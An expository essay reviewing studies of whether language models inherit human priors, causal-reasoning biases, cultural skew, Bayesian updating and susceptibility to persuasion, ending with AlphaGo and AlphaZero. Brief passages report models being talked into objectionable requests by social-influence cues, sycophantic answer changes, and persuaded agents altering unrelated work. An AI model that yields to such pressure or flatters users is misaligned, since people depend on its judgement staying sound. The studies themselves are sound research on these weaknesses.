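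Suppose a town is either wet, with rain on three days in four, or dry, with rain on one day in four. Each learner hears about the weather on one day and says which kind of town it is. They all begin by giving "wet" a probability of 0.2. By Bayes' theorem:

P(wet | rain) = (0.2 × 0.75) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 3/7

P(wet | no rain) = (0.2 × 0.25) ÷ (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 1/13

If the first answer is "wet", the next learner hears about rain with probability 3/4, and so says "wet" with probability 3/4 × 3/7 + 1/4 × 1/13, or about 0.34. This falls to 0.22 and then 0.20 over the next two rounds. If the first answer is "dry", the chance of "wet" rises from 0 to 0.16, 0.19 and then 0.20. Both chains settle at the prior of 0.2, although no learner stated it. The first answer matters less each round because one day's weather is weak evidence about the town, while the prior affects every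 guess.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) set out the conditions for this result in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. All the learners must have the same prior and assign the same probability to the evidence under each hypothesis, and the researcher must generate evidence with those probabilities. Each learner must also answer at random in proportion to its updated beliefs, so that after hearing about rain it says "wet" with probability 3/7. If learners always gave the likelier answer, they would say "dry" whatever the weather, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that they had been certain from the start.

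### Cakes, Pharaohs and coins

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. To recover the model's prior about lifespans, they gave it a man's current age and asked what age he would reach. They then picked a new current age at random between 1 and its answer, and asked again. They did the same with film takings, film running times, poem lengths, cake baking times and the lengths of pharaohs' reigns. Other chains concerned the strength of causes and the bias of a coin.

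For all six everyday quantities, the most common values in GPT-4's priors matched those that earlier experiments had found in people. It is hard to say how close the match was, because Zhu and Griffiths had to compare the priors by eye with published charts of the human results. They also tested whether the recovered priors about causes could predict new judgements by GPT-4. For causes that prevent something, the predictions correlated at 0.79 with the model's judgements, compared with 0.72 for predictions from a prior that treats every strength as equally likely. For causes that produce something, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85.

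GPT-4 and people agree about how long cakes take to bake, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4 inherited human assumptions, because anyone who knows the baking times will have much the same prior. Pharaohs' reigns are more informative because people overestimate them by applying modern expectations about lifespans to ancient Egypt. GPT-4's expectations were more accurate, presumably because it had learned the lengths of the reigns from history books without picking up how people guess when they haven't read those books.

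The coin results also looked human-like, but they may not reveal a prior. In each round, GPT-4 saw ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. The chains drifted to the extremes, as human chains do. If they did reveal a prior, it would mean that GPT-4 expected most coins to land always heads or always tails.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a more mundane explanation. Suppose a model has no prior assumptions about coins and simply repeats the frequency in its input, so that 3 heads in 10 flips become 30 in 100. The next ten flips, drawn at that rate, might give 2 heads or 5, and the number changes randomly from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10. It then stays there, because a model given ten heads in ten predicts a hundred in a hundred. On average the number neither rises nor falls, so a chain that starts at 3 heads ends at all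 heads with probability 0.3 and at all tails with probability 0.7.

Starting the chains in different places tests this explanation, because a real prior should produce the same final distribution from any reasonable start. Cui and Yu ran this test on six models from 2024. The coin results differed between models. GPT-4o mini's chains ended almost exactly where the frequency-repeating rule predicts, so they revealed no prior. Two Claude models' chains settled around half heads wherever they started, and Llama 3.1 70B's favoured low numbers. GPT-4o's ended at nearly all heads, apparently because the model avoided predicting zero heads and so could never get stuck at all tails. On lifespans, however, all six models settled on similar distributions from every start, so the evidence for a shared prior about lifespans still holds.

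### Judging causes

A car that won't start may have a flat battery or an empty tank. Learning that the tank is empty should make a flat battery seem less likely, because the empty tank already explains why the car won't start. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people tend to do too little of it. People also tend to commit a Markov violation by treating one cause as a sign of the other before they know whether anything has gone wrong, even when told that the two causes are independent.

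Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 models on 11 judgements of this kind and compared them with earlier answers from 48 students at New York University. They measured explaining away as

P(flat battery | won't start, tank full) − P(flat battery | won't start, tank empty)

though their own stories were about the economy, the weather and society. The students scored about 0.1 and most models scored much higher. Most models also treated the two causes as independent, as instructed, when the students did not. So on two well-documented human leanings, most of these models did not resemble people, although they had learned from people's writing.

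The low human score may not be a mistake, however, because the stories gave no probabilities and people had to supply their own. Suppose each cause is present half the time and produces the effect in 80% of cases. If nothing else can produce the effect, the probability of one cause given the effect is 1 when the other cause is absent and 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.80) = 0.55 when it is present, so the score is 0.45. If something unmentioned would produce the effect half the time, the probabilities are 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.50) = 0.64 and 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90) = 0.52, and the score is only 0.12. Someone who assumes that the stories leave out other causes should therefore do much less explaining away.

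When Dettki and colleagues fitted this sort of calculation to the answers, the students' answers implied a larger role for unmentioned causes than most models' answers did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers implied almost no role for them. The instructions did not specify whether the stated causes were the only ones, so part of the difference may come from different prior assumptions about how complete a description is. Different priors are a weaker justification for the Markov violations, because the students had been told that the causes were independent.

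An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), compared how people and four models judge causes. GPT-4o and Claude 3 followed the rules of probability more closely than people did, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro often did worse than people. Even models from the same period did not all judge causes the same way.

Models do show another human bias. In the blicket test, a machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The rule is either "or", where any one blicket is enough, or "and", where all of them are needed. Adults tend to assume "or" even when the evidence points to "and", whereas four-year-olds follow the evidence. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that most models behaved like the adults, and suggests that the models inherited the bias from text that adults wrote.

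The results from children make it more plausible that models learned the bias from human writing. Four-year-olds lack the bias, so adults probably acquire it, and their writing could pass it on. But adults may acquire it because single causes are more common in daily life, in which case a model could learn it from any accurate record of the world. GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias considerably by having a model list many possible rules, treat them as equally likely and choose tests to eliminate them. The models could therefore work with "and" rules but gave them too little weight at the start, as one would expect if the bias were a prior.

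In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults and models choose their own tests. Four objects and two kinds of rule gave 2⁵ = 32 hypotheses to tell apart. The table shows how often each solver got both the rule and the objects right.

| Solver | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
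| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Choosing their own tests helped the adults, who identified the "and" rule 82% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only watched someone else's tests. Part of the remaining gap between the "and" and "or" rules comes from the task. Under an "or" rule, a single object that lights the machine is strong evidence, while under an "and" rule, a pair that lights it leaves open whether one object would have been enough. GPT-5, already more than a year old, had almost no gap and did better than the average adult. If the weaker models inherited a human prior, a stronger model could still find the right answer once it could gather evidence.

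People are also prone to see causes where there are none. If 40 of 100 patients recover with a pill and 40 of 100 recover without it, there is no reason to think the pill works. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 medical scenarios like this and asked them to rate each treatment from 0 (ineffective) to 100. The median ratings were 75.7 for GPT-4o mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. People make the same mistake, but how closely the models resemble them is unknown, because the study tested no people and the models may simply avoid the ends of a scale. The models also had to answer without working through the numbers.

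Language models can also differ from people in everyday judgments about cause and blame. People are more likely to call something a cause if it was unusual or broke a rule. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the majority human verdict on only 45% of questions about causes, and it sometimes overlooked how broken rules affect human verdicts. Of its 78 errors, 44 were on questions whose expected answer was "ambiguous". On the other questions, it agreed with people about 65% of the time.

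### Simplicity before any training

Neural networks favour simple patterns before they are trained on any text, so a language model that prefers simple explanations, as humans do, may not have learned that preference from human writing.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible rules for answering them. The researchers set a network's weights at random, recorded which rule it followed, and repeated this 100 million times. Simple rules, whose lists of 128 answers a compression program could shorten a great deal, came up far more often than they would have if every rule had been equally likely. In that case, nearly all the recorded rules would have looked random.

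The probability that the network followed any one rule fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the rule's complexity. But the number of rules with complexity *K* grows as 2ᴷ, which nearly cancels this drop. The network was therefore about as likely to follow a simple rule as a complicated one, even though there are far more complicated rules.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than guessing on the other half. The ordinary network did well when the true rule was simple. To test whether its preference for simplicity was responsible, they weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The altered network still fitted the training half perfectly but made many more mistakes on the rest. When the true rule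 was very complex, both networks did badly.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found a similar preference in language models. They had untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce ten-digit strings of 0s and 1s. Repetitive strings such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 appeared much more often than jumbled ones, and pretraining made the preference stronger. They also tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, which comes from (2 + *i*) × *i*. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, and the largest version favoured simple sequences most.

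If a model and a person both favour the simpler explanation, this is poor evidence that the model inherited the preference. A better explanation is that both arrived at it separately because it works, though in the model's case this happened partly through engineers' choice of design. Goldblum and colleagues show that real datasets are far more orderly than random ones, so designs that favour simple patterns will usually work better, and engineers keep them. But according to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the preference depends on details such as the formula each artificial neuron uses to turn its inputs into an output, and the usual designs are not ideal for every real task.

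Two learners can both prefer simplicity and still disagree about what is simple. Someone who thinks in terms of "grue" needs a complicated definition for "green". These experiments measure simplicity by repetition, compression or the length of a formula, and learners who agree on all of those measures could still disagree about which of two theories of history is simpler. The random starting weights also give each network preferences unrelated to simplicity or to people. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, 2026) found that an untrained network already favours some tokens over others, and that enough of this bias survives long training to tell apart two models that differ only in their random starting weights.

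*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretraining can also give a network entirely different leanings from those of a network trained from scratch. So human writing probably contributes little to the general leaning toward simplicity, but it may strongly shape the concepts a model uses in simple explanations.

### Whose assumptions?

Many of these comparisons use a fairly narrow group of humans, such as 48 students in New York. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared early chat models with people from many countries. The models most resembled people from societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The resemblance fell steeply as a society's cultural distance from these populations increased (a correlation of −0.70).

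More recent work finds the same skew. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) places models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by how their people answer questions about values. Models told to answer as "a typical person" landed among the Catholic countries of Europe. When told to answer as someone from a particular country, they consistently fell short of that country's real position. Their answers also varied much less than those of real people, so asking a model repeatedly is more like asking one person repeatedly than surveying a population.

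*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) is the largest recent comparison of models with people. It uses ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies, who judged how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour would be in each of 10 situations. The models underestimated how much societies differ and got some of the differences wrong. The human ratings are an imperfect standard, because in the average society 70% of the participants were students.

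More human data does not automatically solve the problem. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) finds that post-training erases differences between cultures, and that even further training on survey answers does the same. A model might contain a good deal of information about how people in Ghana and Japan differ and still fail to reproduce those differences when it answers for them.

Values and manners differ from standards of inference, and a culture's views on politeness may have no bearing on how its members weigh evidence. Some leanings seem to be widespread. Psychologists have found the adult preference for "or" rules in several cultures, for example. But people often argue from premises they expect everyone to share, such as what a family owes its elders. Where societies disagree about such a premise, a model is likely to start from the version most common in its training data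 and in its raters' preferences.

### Changing one's mind by the right amount

Bayes' theorem also says how far new evidence should move a reasoner, whatever its prior:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence | alternative)

Researchers can test this without deciding which prior is correct. They ask the reasoner for all four quantities and check whether its answers are consistent with each other.

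When people see new evidence, they usually change their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants judging an AI system's accuracy changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' theorem required. Someone who should have gone from 50% to 90% would have stopped at about 70%.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five families of pretrained-only models and found that the larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely. Human ratings cannot explain this, because the models had never received any. Copying people's cautious updates would not explain it either. The prediction task is a likelier cause. A model reading the start of a document has to work out what kind of document it is, and it predicts the next words better if it revises its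 guesses correctly. In that case, the models would have converged on Bayesian updating because it improves prediction, even though they learned from human text.

The agreement is far from perfect. *BASIL* (2025) cites earlier research in which models strayed further from Bayes' theorem than people did. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models took part in simulated trials with evidence from the prosecution or the defence. Large models' beliefs were moderately correlated with the correct ones, but telling them to follow Bayes' theorem did not remove the errors. The large models could also imitate several non-Bayesian ways of updating when the researchers supplied the equations, so an error that looks human may be an imitation requested in the prompt.

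When models do go wrong, they may make nearly the opposite mistake from people who update too cautiously. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude a task from a 2019 psychology experiment, with judgements such as how likely a man or a woman is to be a pilot. Both people and models departed measurably from Bayes' theorem but were fairly accurate. In one part of the study, however, 99.0% of GPT-4o's answers and 95.6% of Claude's implied that the evidence would be impossible if the hypothesis were false. Such evidence should make anyone certain of the hypothesis unless they had already ruled it out, and most of the models' final estimates were 95% or higher.

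In the same study, Claude also rated how fair and just someone was for making a Bayesian judgement of this kind. People in the original experiment had criticised others for judgements that they also made themselves. Claude gave the person the lowest possible score every time, although its own estimates followed Bayes' rule reasonably well. Nothing in probability theory calls for that disapproval, so Claude very probably learned it from people.

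## Are language models persuaded by what persuades people?

Evidence can change people's minds, but so can confident language, a moving story or the speaker's reputation. If language models learned from people how to respond to persuasion, the same messages should persuade both, and messages that fail to persuade people should also fail on models.

### Believing, acting and complying

Studies of persuasion often don't distinguish between a change in stated belief, a change in action, and compliance with a request. Suppose a man argues over lunch that his office should change its paper supplier. One colleague tells him he is right, another cancels next month's order, and a third signs the cancellation form he hands her because she wants to get back to work. His argument may have convinced the first two, but the third might have signed without hearing any argument.

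Language models seem open to some of the same social pressures as people, though their compliance is only indirect evidence about whether arguments persuade them. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that classic social-influence cues raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models. The rise was smaller than in their earlier study of an older model.

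### 3,016 pairs of replies

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum therefore provides real arguments, along with judgments of whether they worked from the people they were meant to persuade.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 2,262 posts whose authors had given a delta to someone's opening reply without further discussion. They matched each winning reply with a randomly chosen losing reply to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs. They then had eight models judge every reply separately, instructing each model to play the original poster and decide whether the reply had completely or substantially changed its view.

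The models' verdicts matched the posters' in only 54% to 59% of cases. Chen and colleagues express this as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Exactly half of these replies had won a delta, so chance agreement is 0.5 no matter how often a model answers "changed". The table shows the results for two of the models, scaled to 1,000 replies.

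| | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite: changed | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite: unchanged | GLM-4.7: changed | GLM-4.7: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster gave a delta (500 replies) | 420 | 80 | 191 | 309 |
| Poster gave no delta (500 replies) | 376 | 124 | 134 | 366 |

Gemini agreed with the posters on 420 + 124 = 544 replies, so its kappa is (0.544 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.09. GLM-4.7 agreed on 557, so its kappa is about 0.11. The two models matched the posters about equally badly, even though one accepted most arguments and the other rejected most. Across all eight models, kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test.

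The models agreed with one another more than with the posters, with kappas between 0.190 and 0.548. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment, seven of the eight models gave largely the same verdicts as before.

But a model's verdict depended heavily on its role. In a second version of the experiment, the models acted as outside observers and predicted whether the poster's view had changed. All eight became more likely to answer "unchanged", and Gemini gave the same verdict in both roles only 41% of the time. Neither role requires the model to report whether it finds the argument convincing itself, and a model playing a stubborn person might reject an argument it would otherwise accept. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether models can stand in for people in simulations, which was the researchers' main concern, than of what persuades the models themselves.

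### Would another person have done better?

The kappa of 0.178, which seems very low, measures agreement with one person's reaction to each reply. Chen and colleagues did not have other people judge the same replies, so their results do not show how well a second human would have matched the poster.

A second human would probably not have done very well. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia, 2026), another analysis of the forum, calls the delta an "idiosyncratic, binary signal" that almost certainly misses smaller changes of mind. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a losing reply may have persuaded the poster later in the conversation. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), the study that compiled the collection, found that people who joined a discussion early were more likely to win a delta, but the models were given only the text of a reply, not its timing.

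Even with two replies side by side, it is hard to tell from the text which one persuaded the original poster. In *Winning Arguments*, choosing the longer of two similarly worded replies picked the persuasive one 60% of the time, and a statistical model that also compared the reply's wording with the post's did only about five percentage points better. In a different task from the same study, people guessed which of two original posters was open to persuasion and were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

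*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports the closest comparison between two humans. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments, each pair supporting the same side of the same case, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. They made the same choice for only 100 pairs. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.116, within the range of the eight models on ChangeMyView.

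Suppose a poster's verdict matches a typical reader's 60% of the time, and a model's matches the typical reader's 90% of the time. If the mismatches are independent, the model will match the poster in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of cases, for a kappa of 0.16. Several models like this would agree closely with one another but only slightly more than chance with the posters. Models with fairly human standards could therefore show low agreement with the posters and higher agreement among themselves. Having a panel of people judge the same replies would test this explanation.

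### New ideas, length and emotion

The posters' quirks could hide a pattern in their verdicts but are unlikely to reverse one, so it is more informative to compare which features of an argument predicted success with posters and with models. Chen and colleagues estimated an odds ratio for each feature. A ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with more changes of view, and below 1 with fewer.

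| Feature | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply with links to sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply whose vocabulary differs more from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply with more definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not reliable) |
| Reply with more use of "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not reliable) | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Posters and models both favoured longer replies and replies with sources. This is poor evidence that the models inherited this preference from people, because such replies often contain more reasons. The shared-error test needs a preference that doesn't help pick out replies with more reasons.

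Posters were more likely to change their view when a reply used words that were not in the post, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. *Winning Arguments* had also found that different wording was the best predictor of success with posters. Both studies draw on the same collection, so they do not show that people elsewhere share this preference. Still, this difference is the clearest sign in the comparison that models respond to something different than posters do.

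Chen and colleagues also describe the models as more responsive than posters to formatting such as bullet points, but the evidence for this difference is much weaker. The odds ratios were nearly identical, at 1.06 for posters and 1.05 for models, and only the models' figure was statistically significant. Eight models judged every reply, so there were eight times as many verdicts from models as from posters, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

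GPT-5.1 labeled each reply as appealing to reason, emotion or credibility, such as the writer's experience or an expert's authority. Purely emotional replies persuaded posters 41.7% of the time and models 24.3% of the time, but there were only about 60 of them, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Models gave more weight to credibility when it accompanied other appeals. The roughly 900 replies that combined all three appeals persuaded posters 57.1% of the time and models 65.9% of the time.

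Agreement between people and models was about as low on factual claims as on questions of value or policy, even though they could rely on shared standards of evidence for factual claims.

### What happens when models argue for longer

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured models' own positions instead of having them play someone else. They asked a model a question, had it debate a model from another company, and then asked it the question again. Separately, they gave it tasks in which its actions would imply a position. For example, a model that supports veganism might book a vegan restaurant.

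In other experiments, the models read up to 80,000 words of political writing before answering survey questions on topics such as gun control. The table shows how often their positions changed.

| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: action | Reading: stated belief | Reading: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
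| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs more often than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often. In longer conversations aimed at persuading these two models, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while changes in action kept growing. Checking only a model's stated beliefs after a short exchange could therefore miss much of the effect.

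What the models found persuasive is harder to determine. Half of the debate questions were moral dilemmas, which have no answer key for judging whether a change of mind was an improvement. The other half were about whether to grant a possibly unsafe request, where a change of belief is hard to distinguish from greater willingness to comply. Geng and colleagues also did not put people through the same debates, so we cannot tell from their figures whether people would have changed their views more or less than the models did.

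After reading a text, the models generally stated beliefs closer to its politics. To test whether specific arguments were responsible, the researchers hid the sentences most closely related to each question. With up to 200 sentences hidden, conservative texts still changed 83% to 90% of Grok 4's answers in a small follow-up test. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its information on the topic. But when Grok 4 read only the related sentences, 77% to 90% of its answers changed. Either part of these texts was therefore nearly enough on its own to produce the changes, and the test does not show that the arguments had no effect.

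A model may also change its position after an argument for reasons that have little to do with how the argument is made. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested small models on controversial claims and checked whether a change of position survived eight unrelated questions. With no persuasive tactic, GPT-4.1-nano made a lasting change in 51.5% of trials. Tactics such as logical appeals and expert endorsements raised this to between 63% and 69%. Llama-3.1-8B changed its position in 86.7% of trials without a tactic, and less often with one. Reporting only the results with persuasion would make both models look far more responsive to arguments than they were.

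Persuasion also changed behavior that the arguments did not address. After Jeong and colleagues persuaded an agent on a matter unrelated to its task, it spent 56% longer on web research than in the baseline condition and visited 16.3% more websites. How easily an agent changed its stated position did not reliably predict how much its later work changed. We would not expect these changes in someone who had found the argument compelling, since a new opinion about online privacy gives no reason to research diabetes differently.

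Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, measured how well six older or smaller models resisted repeated attempts to persuade them of false answers. On general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0% for resistance and Llama 3.2-3B scored 4.3%. Of the changes Llama made, 82.5% came in the first round. The average resistance score across models was 43.5% for general knowledge and 18.0% for medical questions.

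Larger models were not always harder to persuade. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 averaged 49.3% across three subjects, while the 72-billion-parameter version averaged 32.5%. Because models differ so much, there is no single level of persuadability to compare with the human one.

### Do better arguments win?

A good judge should be open to persuasion and also care which argument is better. Suttle and Lillis tested models as judges in 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so each side's position presumably had some merit. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided between opposing arguments.

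Every judge favoured some advocates over others, although each advocate argued both sides of the cases. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge. So better arguments did win more often, if "better" means written by an advocate who was more successful at persuading models. The two law graduates also rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, but neither ranked GPT-4o's last, as the model judges consistently did. The models may have been responding to qualities that the graduates did not consider important.

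Legal substance seems to have had a small effect. In eight contests, an advocate that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case faced a copy of itself that had not. The informed advocate won all eight, usually narrowly, with 51% to 68% of the decisions. The choice of advocate generally mattered more in American cases than in Irish ones. Models probably know American law better, so this is some evidence that the judges were recognising good legal points and not only good style.

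The order of the arguments often affected the outcome, though it should not have. When Suttle and Lillis reversed it, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 11% of trials, and GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning did so in 58%. GPT-5-nano had also seemed to be one of the judges least affected by the advocates' skill. This was probably because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones, since it changed its answer 82% of the time when given only the argument against its original answer.

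The larger commercial models were much harder to persuade with a one-sided argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed their answers in 7% to 19% of cases, compared with at least 72% for every model with openly available weights. But when the conversation included Claude's own earlier answer, the rate for Claude with its larger reasoning budget rose from 11% to 55%. People, by contrast, often defend an answer they have committed to. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models can acquire in post-training.

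None of this shows whether models can tell a valid argument from a fallacious one when someone is trying to persuade them. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Truth or Sophistry?*, which uses factual questions and ten kinds of fallacy. In one example, the fallacious argument is that silicon must be the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. The right answer is oxygen. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly and on which it did not change its answer when given only the false claim. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer.

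DeepSeek-V3 avoided the wrong answer in 89.5% of cases on average, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 59.8%. Within the Llama family, resistance rose with size, reaching 77.2% for the largest version. That version resisted circular reasoning 93% of the time, but resisted equivocation, which uses one word in two senses, only 29% of the time. These are older models, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may do better.

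Shen and colleagues' test had an advantage over LOGICOM, an earlier test in which models debated questions with no agreed answer, such as whether the school day should be longer. A model that changes its mind on such a question has not necessarily made a mistake. But Shen and colleagues did not compare fallacies with sound arguments, and the model that wrote the fallacies could also draw on a supply of invented facts. A model that believed an invented fact might change its answer for a good reason, even if it would have rejected the fallacy.

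Researchers could test whether models respond to an argument's logic by writing a valid and a fallacious argument for the same conclusion, with equally believable premises. If models accepted the valid version much more often, they would be responding to the logic. Giving people the same arguments would show whether the fallacies that fool models also fool people.

When Shen and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step, its resistance to most types of fallacy rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. The exception was the appeal to authority, where resistance fell by about two points.

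## Do further training and greater ability move AI away from human norms?

Pretraining gives a language model many human habits of reasoning, good and bad, and later training can change any of them. It can remove human errors, so that the model reasons better than people do, or add habits that people would not recognise as good reasoning.

If a bank's loan-assessment model starts to agree with human loan officers less often, it may have become better or worse at the job. It might have stopped being swayed by an irrelevant number in the file that still sways the officers, or it might have started marking applicants down because their reference numbers end in 7. Either change could lower the rate of agreement by the same amount.

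One could tell the two apart by showing the model's reasoning to competent people with time to think, and seeing whether they come to accept it and get better results when they use it on new cases. Both are needed, because people sometimes accept well-written bad arguments, and a method that works reliably could still be strange if no expert could learn it.

### Learning Go and chess with and without people

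Board games allow a clean comparison because developers can leave out human examples and the final result shows who played better. To build AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind first trained a network to predict human experts' moves (Silver 2016). It then had the network play against itself and adjusted it towards winning, even where that made its predictions of human moves less accurate. Language models now go through a similar sequence when reinforcement learning follows pretraining.

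Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, it began with random moves. In each position, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which usually led to a better move than the network would have chosen unaided. Training then adjusted the network to favour that move and predict the winner. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

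The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. Its first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions from a collection of professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within a day. By the error figures in the paper, AlphaGo Zero's network also predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately (0.177 against 0.207, where lower is better), although the paper's text states the opposite.

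The difference of five percentage points is small compared with the agreement. A Go position often offers more than a hundred legal moves, and a network that had never seen a person play chose the professional's move about half the time. This is strong evidence of convergence. A larger version, trained for 40 days, played better and matched the professionals' moves slightly more often (51.3%), so greater skill does not necessarily make an AI's play less human.

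AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, but came to play previously unknown variations more often. It also learned about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human players learn about them early.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) followed *Mastering the Game of Go* and introduced AlphaZero. Given only the rules, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined its network and found many strong correspondences with human chess concepts.

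Evidence from another chess network is more mixed. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. Alternatively, the network may no longer need to keep a concept in a readable form after using it to choose a move.

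### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn anything about chess from AlphaZero that people didn't already know.

For a given position, the researchers compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that consistently separated the two, and called each direction a concept. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked it could learn it from example positions, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest. Many of the discarded concepts were probably familiar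 or applied to only a single position.

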